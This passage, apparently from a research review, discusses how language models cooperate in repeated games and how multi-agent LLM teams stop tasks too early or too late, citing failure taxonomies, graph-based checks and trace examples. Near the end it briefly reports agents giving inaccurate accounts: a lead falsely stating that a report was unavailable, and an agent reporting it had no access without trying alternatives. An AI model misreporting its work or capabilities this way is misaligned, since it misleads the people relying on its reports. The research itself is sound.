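A comparison of known and unknown ends should also keep the average length the same, or the difference in cooperation could come from playing more rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does this by matching the expected number of rounds. Its payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10 give a threshold of 35/65, or about 0.54.

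Researchers can also forget that they hid the game's length from the players. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played 15 rounds and could see the current round number but not the total. The first version of the paper compared their cooperation with the prediction of backward induction, which is defection in every round. The second version corrects this, because backward induction applies only when players know which round is last.

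### Language models with and without a known end

The models in that study cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of choices through round 15. They could not know it was the last round, and they showed no sign of an end effect.

The results are very different when models know the length. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 7,668 sequences of ten-round cooperation games. Some models cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Others still cooperated most of the time in round 10, when nobody could punish them for defecting. The contrast between the two studies is only suggestive, because they used different models and those in the 15-round games could also send each other messages. But a drop to zero in the last round is hard to explain unless those models were responding to the end of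 the game.

These models defected only in round 10, which is the first step of backward induction. If they had followed it completely, they would have defected in every round. Defecting only in round 10 is still sensible if they expected the other player to cooperate until then.

It is less clear why some models kept cooperating. Their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, which suggests that they valued cooperation for its own sake. But the paper's results don't rule out that they just didn't apply backward induction. Asking each model what it expects the other player to do could help settle this. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) asks models this in both finite games and games where chance decides whether there is another round.

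A language model that reads the number of rounds in its prompt can move its defection from round 10 to round 500 when the prompt gives 500 rounds instead of 10. A recurrent agent that learned in training to defect in round 50 needs more training to change that timing, because it is stored in the agent's weights.

Models seem to respond much less to the probability of another round than to a known end. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes two earlier studies that varied this probability. In one, language models cooperated a lot, but changing the probability made little difference. In the other, GPT-4 did not respond to the probability, although it is the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games.

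Sometimes a model gets the probability wrong. In a tournament in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Gemini reasoned that the game would last four rounds on average and decided that cooperation was worthwhile. The correct average is 1.33 rounds. Four would be right if 75 per cent were the chance of continuing. The mistake matters because, in theory, cooperation is worthwhile only when the chance of continuing is above the threshold of 0.5, and here it was 0.25.

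In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, systems that let models see each other's reputation worked better when another round was less likely. This is the opposite of the expected effect, because a less certain future should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The reputation systems also worked better when the reputation covered a shorter window.

The second finding fits with *The Memory Curse*, which reports that letting language models recall more of the past eroded their intention to cooperate, even though they were told that another round was 99 per cent likely. If this holds generally, cooperation between language models could decline in a long game even when its length is hidden, because the record of past rounds keeps growing. An experimenter could separate this effect from the effect of an expected end by hiding the length and varying how many past rounds the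 models are shown.

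## Teams of language-model agents that stop too early or too late

In the repeated games above, a rule ended the game whatever the players did. A team of language-model agents that writes a program or prepares a legal memo usually has to decide when the job is finished. One agent ends the run by sending a message or calling a tool, and it can do this too soon, too late or never. Records of such teams are therefore useful evidence of whether agents recognise that a shared task is over, which the lever game could not test.

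These agents, though, are general-purpose language models with instructions and tools. Nobody meta-trained them on short episodes with varied partners, and they have no training horizon comparable to the 50 steps of the lever game. Their stopping errors are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent like Charakorn's would keep up its reward in episodes much longer than those it trained on.

### How often each error occurs

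In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces, which are complete logs, from teams built with seven popular frameworks. Human experts read 150 traces closely and sorted the problems into 14 failure modes, a list called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Experts who labelled the same traces independently agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model, which had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts, then labelled the rest. The newest version of the data, from October 2025, has 1,642 traces.

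Two of the 14 modes concern when agents stop. Agents are "unaware of termination conditions" if they don't recognise what should end their exchange, and they may then carry on needlessly. "Premature termination" means stopping before they have shared the necessary information or met their objective. In the newest version, unawareness of termination conditions accounts for 12.4 per cent and premature termination for 6.2 per cent.

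These seem to be percentages of all failure labels, not of the 1,642 traces. The 14 figures add up to 100, which would be unlikely for percentages of traces because one trace can have several labels. So nearly one label in five concerned stopping, and stopping too late was twice as common as stopping too early.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier version of MAST, based on about 200 traces, in which misalignment between agents made up 36.94 per cent of failures. In the newest version, the share is 32.3 per cent. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' work automatically, omits the frequencies of individual failure modes because they changed between revisions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives 12.4 and 6.2 per cent as rates in its own agents' runs, but these figures match MAST's to the decimal, so they should not count as a second measurement.

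The averages also hide large differences between frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT both imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as manager and programmer. With a Qwen model, Cemri and colleagues counted these errors per 100 traces:

| Framework | Unaware of termination conditions | Premature termination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 94 | 1 |
| MetaGPT | 3 | 47 |

The opposite errors probably come more from how each framework organises and ends the work than from the model's ability to judge when a job is done. One error rate alone is uninformative. ChatDev, for example, almost never stopped too early, but its agents hardly ever recognised when to stop.

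### Definitions that a program can check

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DIG to Heal*, define both errors for teams without fixed roles, in which any agent can divide the job, pass parts of it on or submit the final result. A program records the work as a graph. Each message or partial result is a node, and so is each occasion on which an agent acts. Arrows lead from a message to the action that used it, and from an action to whatever it produced. Let V_E(t) be the set of messages and results up to time t, R(t) the work that agents still have to deal with, and e_∞ the final submission. Then the two errors are

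$$\text{early termination:}\quad e_\infty \in V_E(t)\ \text{ and some } e \in R(t) \text{ has no path to } e_\infty$$

$$\text{missing termination:}\quad R(t) = \varnothing\ \text{ and } e_\infty \notin V_E(t) \text{ for longer than a set time}$$

Suppose an agent divides a list into four parts and sends each to a different colleague. If an agent submits a result that combines only three of them, no path leads from the fourth part to the submission, so the team has stopped early. If the agents have combined all four but nobody submits the result, termination is missing. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from deadlock, where work remains but no agent is acting. Both teams look inactive from outside, but the deadlocked team should resume work, while the other should submit its result.

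The program also tries to repair these errors. It holds each new message until it has checked the graph. It returns an early submission to its sender with information about the unfinished work. If a submission is missing, it notifies the agents that no work is left.

Yang and colleagues tested the repairs on a counting task in which each agent can only process pieces up to a certain size, its capability. They ran each setting ten times:

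| Team | Size of job, relative to the team's combined capability | Error without repairs | Error with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 equal agents | 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 4 equal agents | 2 | 0.688 | 0.588 |
| 6 equal agents | 1 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| 6 equal agents | 2 | 0.850 | 0.775 |
| 4 unequal agents | 1 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 4 unequal agents | 2 | 0.735 | 0.533 |
| 6 unequal agents | 1 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
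| 6 unequal agents | 2 | 0.847 | 0.568 |

The error is the share of the job missing from the submitted result, or the excess if the result covers more than the whole job. So an omission and a duplication of the same size would cancel out.

The repairs helped in seven of the eight settings, but the size of the job mattered much more. In the smaller jobs, each agent could do its share in one piece, and the teams were fairly reliable. When the job doubled in size, the agents had to take on further pieces, and the error rose to between 0.69 and 0.85. The results don't separate stopping too soon from other problems, such as repeated work, so it is unclear how much of the rise it caused.

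In a single run with 20 agents, the program caught four early submissions and one missing submission, and the team finished within 70 seconds. Without repairs, the same team produced no result in 120 seconds. Repairs usually slowed smaller teams, because those teams kept working when they would otherwise have handed in an incomplete result.

The graph shows whether an agent acted on a message, but not whether it did the work correctly. If the agents forgot part of the job when they divided it up, that part never appears in the graph. This may be one reason large errors remained after the repairs.

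Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, check the content of the work instead. Their tool, AgentScope, converts a log into a graph of steps and asks a language model a narrow question about each possible error. For the two stopping errors, the conditions are

$$\text{termination miss:}\quad \exists\, n_f:\ |N_{post}| > 0 \ \wedge\ \text{continued}(n_f, N_{post})$$

$$\text{premature termination:}\quad \neg\,\text{goalMet}\big(\text{output}_{last},\ \text{endReq}(H)\big)$$

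Here n_f is a step that gives the final answer, and N_post is the set of steps after it. The function endReq extracts the conditions that the last output must meet from the history H. The language model answers "continued" and "goalMet" with yes or no. The "continued" check counts any activity after the final answer as an error, even a sensible second look at the answer. The "goalMet" check works only if the instructions state the end conditions.

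To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues created 303 failed runs by inserting errors of ten kinds, including both stopping errors, into successful runs. AgentScope named the right kind of error in 42 to 46 per cent of them, depending on the underlying model and on whether it saw the correct solution. A language model that read the whole log at once did so in 18 to 21 per cent. AgentScope found the exact step in 28 to 35 per cent. The score for naming the error is somewhat lenient, since a run counts as correct if any of the kinds named is right. Bi and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so accuracy on the two stopping errors may be higher or lower.

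A specialised tool failed to identify the right kind of error more than half of the time, even with hindsight and a full log. An agent in the middle of a job has to judge whether it is finished without knowing what comes next.

Bi and colleagues did not use MAST's data for this test, because MAST labels each run as a whole without marking where it went wrong. For the same reason, MAST's figures can't show how many steps early or late a team stopped.

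### When no agent sees the whole job

The agents in many teams can't read one another's files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which every agent worked in a sealed environment with its own documents, tools and instructions. Most teams had two to five agents. They could communicate only by message, and only the lead agent could end the run. The agents used models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the errors below are not just weaknesses of older models.

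Lead agents routinely filed the final result before a colleague they had contacted had replied. In one run, the lead and three specialists had to produce a memo on conflicting market-share estimates. The lead wrote to the financial analyst and the technical specialist, and the technical specialist then asked the other two specialists for information. After waiting four times, the lead had the analyst's reply and filed the memo. The technical specialist, which had the expert report, was still waiting to hear from the analyst. When it later tried to send its assessment, the lead could no longer receive messages, so the technical specialist saved the assessment in a folder.

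The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1, because the score covered the finished document and the lead could meet most of the criteria without the missing contribution. A high score for the result is therefore weak evidence that a team stopped at the right time.

The share of runs with this error rose with the size of the team. Some increase is likely even if the lead waits equally long in every team. If each colleague replies in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a lead who contacts one colleague files too early in 10 per cent of runs. A lead who contacts four does so in about 34 per cent, because the probability that all four reply in time is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In the actual runs, colleagues also wrote to one another, which delayed their replies further.

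Waiting longer isn't always right, because a silent agent may be working, finished or waiting for a reply itself. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that current messaging systems can't distinguish a request that an agent is still working on from a deadlock. A lead agent can also wrongly conclude that there is nothing to wait for. One lead reported that an expert report had not been provided, although a specialist it never contacted had the report.

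Other teams never finished. Some lead agents kept asking for material after teammates had told them it was unavailable. In teams that new specialists joined over time, these requests sometimes circulated through the whole team endlessly, and nobody submitted anything. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that these errors occur but do not estimate how often.

An agent in the fully cooperative lever game has none of these difficulties, because it can infer from every point scored that its partner has done its part. In a job with private information, an agent may have done everything it can see needs doing and still not know whether the job is finished.

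### Losing track of the task

In a long run, an agent may also lose track of information. In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) analysed 200 conversations among ten agents that all used the same small language model, Qwen3-8B. The conversations had 14,832 turns in total, or about 74 each. Another language model labelled each turn as coherent or drifted.

Pramanik and colleagues then identified the patterns of internal activity that descriptions of the task, the agent's role and the current shared state produce in the model, and measured how closely the activity in each turn matched them. The match was about 0.80 in coherent turns and 0.43 in drifted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell by nearly the same amount for the task, the role and the shared state. The three measures were also strongly correlated (0.72 to 0.78), so when an agent's activity matched one pattern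 poorly, it usually matched the others poorly too.

This could easily cause stopping errors. An agent that loses track of the task can't judge whether it is done, and one that loses track of the shared state doesn't know what is left to do. But the measurements cover drift, not stopping. They also compare coherent turns with drifted ones rather than early turns with late ones, so they don't by themselves show that drift gets worse as a run gets longer.

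Reminding agents in words, by stating each agent's role in a fixed format or retrieving earlier information, improved the match by at most 0.03 over ordinary prompting. Pramanik and colleagues' method, ATLAS, improved it by 0.31 by adjusting the model's internal activity directly as it writes. When they removed the task, role and state patterns from the network, benchmark performance fell by 7.2 points, compared with 0.8 for an equally large random set, so the patterns do seem to affect what agents do. Users of most commercial models can't use ATLAS, because it requires access to the model's internals. The weak effect of reminders suggests that, for these users, writing the completion criteria into the first prompt may not be enough in a long run.

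### Exchanges that went on too long

In one of the example traces that Cemri and colleagues publish, agents kept talking when they should have ended the conversation. The trace comes from AG2, a framework in which agents solve problems by talking to one another.

Bi and colleagues describe a run that got stuck before the job was done. A web-browsing agent kept clicking on the same page and seeing the same view. The system flagged this as a loop but had no way to force the agent to do something else. A coordinating agent then sent more precise instructions, but the browsing agent kept clicking. The run ended only because a content filter rejected one of the coordinator's requests.

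According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, a work called Token Budgets catalogues 63 incidents from systems in everyday use, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets.

Checking for loops takes more computation in longer runs. AgentScope compares stretches of a run to see whether one repeats another, and the number of calls to the language model grows with the square of the number of suspicious stretches. The loop check was the slowest of AgentScope's ten checks, at about 85 seconds. The whole analysis took about 25 seconds for a run of 4 steps and 750 seconds for one of 120.

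### Why a longer job needs a stricter stopping rule

A rule that makes a team less likely to stop too early usually makes it more likely to stop too late. A simple model shows how the balance depends on the length of the job. Suppose an agent judges after every turn whether the job is finished. While it isn't, the agent wrongly stops with probability a. Once it is, the agent recognises this with probability b at each turn. With n opportunities to stop too soon,

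$$P(\text{early stop}) = 1 - (1-a)^n, \qquad \text{average number of wasted turns} = \frac{1}{b} - 1$$

where the second formula applies to runs that reach the end of the job. Take a = 0.01 and b = 0.8. If two agents have to agree before the team stops, and their errors are independent, these become 0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.8² = 0.64.

| Who decides | Early stop, 50 opportunities | Early stop, 500 opportunities | Wasted turns |
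|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 39% | 99% | 0.25 |
| Two agents who must agree | 0.5% | 5% | 0.56 |

The risk of stopping too early adds up over a longer job, as errors do in H1's chains of problems, but the number of turns wasted by stopping too late stays the same. If a job may be very long, it therefore makes sense to accept some delay at the end to reduce the risk of stopping too early.

A team that never recognises the end of its task would keep running forever, so designers usually add a step cap. This is a time limit of the kind described earlier, and it can stop a team too early. With a cap of 100 steps, the team finishes the 40-item job with the faster partner, who takes 40 steps, but gets only halfway with the slower partner, who needs 200. The system should at least record that the cap ended the run, so that nobody mistakes an unfinished job for a finished one.

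Explicit completion criteria work best if a program can check them. With a criterion such as "the report is complete", the agents still have to judge when to stop, which is what they got wrong before. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, no agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Verification happened only where the system required it, for example when an automatic comparison rejected the first attempt because two outputs differed too much.

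Cemri and colleagues combined several remedies in modified versions of ChatDev. They had noticed that the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. In one version, they changed the instructions so that only the more senior agent could end a discussion, and told the agents that check the work to look for unusual cases specific to the task. In another version, they replaced ChatDev's fixed sequence of stages with a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or when the team reached a maximum number of rounds.

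The original ChatDev succeeded on 8 (25.0 per cent) of 32 small programs, such as a chess game for two players. The new instructions raised this to 11 (34.4 per cent) and the loop to 13 (40.6 per cent). On a set of short programming exercises, where the original already solved 89.6 per cent, the loop added only about two percentage points. These samples are small, and both new versions changed more than the stopping rule. The loop also left 19 of the 32 programs unsuccessful. In each of those cases the team still made one of the two errors, because either the chief technology officer approved a program that wasn't ready or the cap ended the run first.

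The loop lets one agent decide when to stop. With a joint stop signal (second row of the table above), the team finishes only when all agents confirm that they are done. Something similar happened in one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations over a cloud contract. Before filing, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the exact terms it planned to file and asked it to object if anything differed. Both agents then filed matching records.

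Agents can also agree to stop too soon. In the contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements had matching terms but left possible gains unused. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an analysis of 3,211 failed runs with several rounds of discussion, lists premature consensus among the causes. It covered only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often quick agreement is justified.

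The independence assumed in the table is also optimistic, because agents often adopt one another's mistakes. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tasks, a team had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one agent could reach the internet. When its built-in browsing tool didn't work, it reported that it had no access. It didn't try another route, though one was enough to find the answer in a different run. The other agents couldn't tell that the report was wrong, and the team failed. If agents accept each other's reports like this, asking a second agent to confirm that it is time to stop adds little protection.
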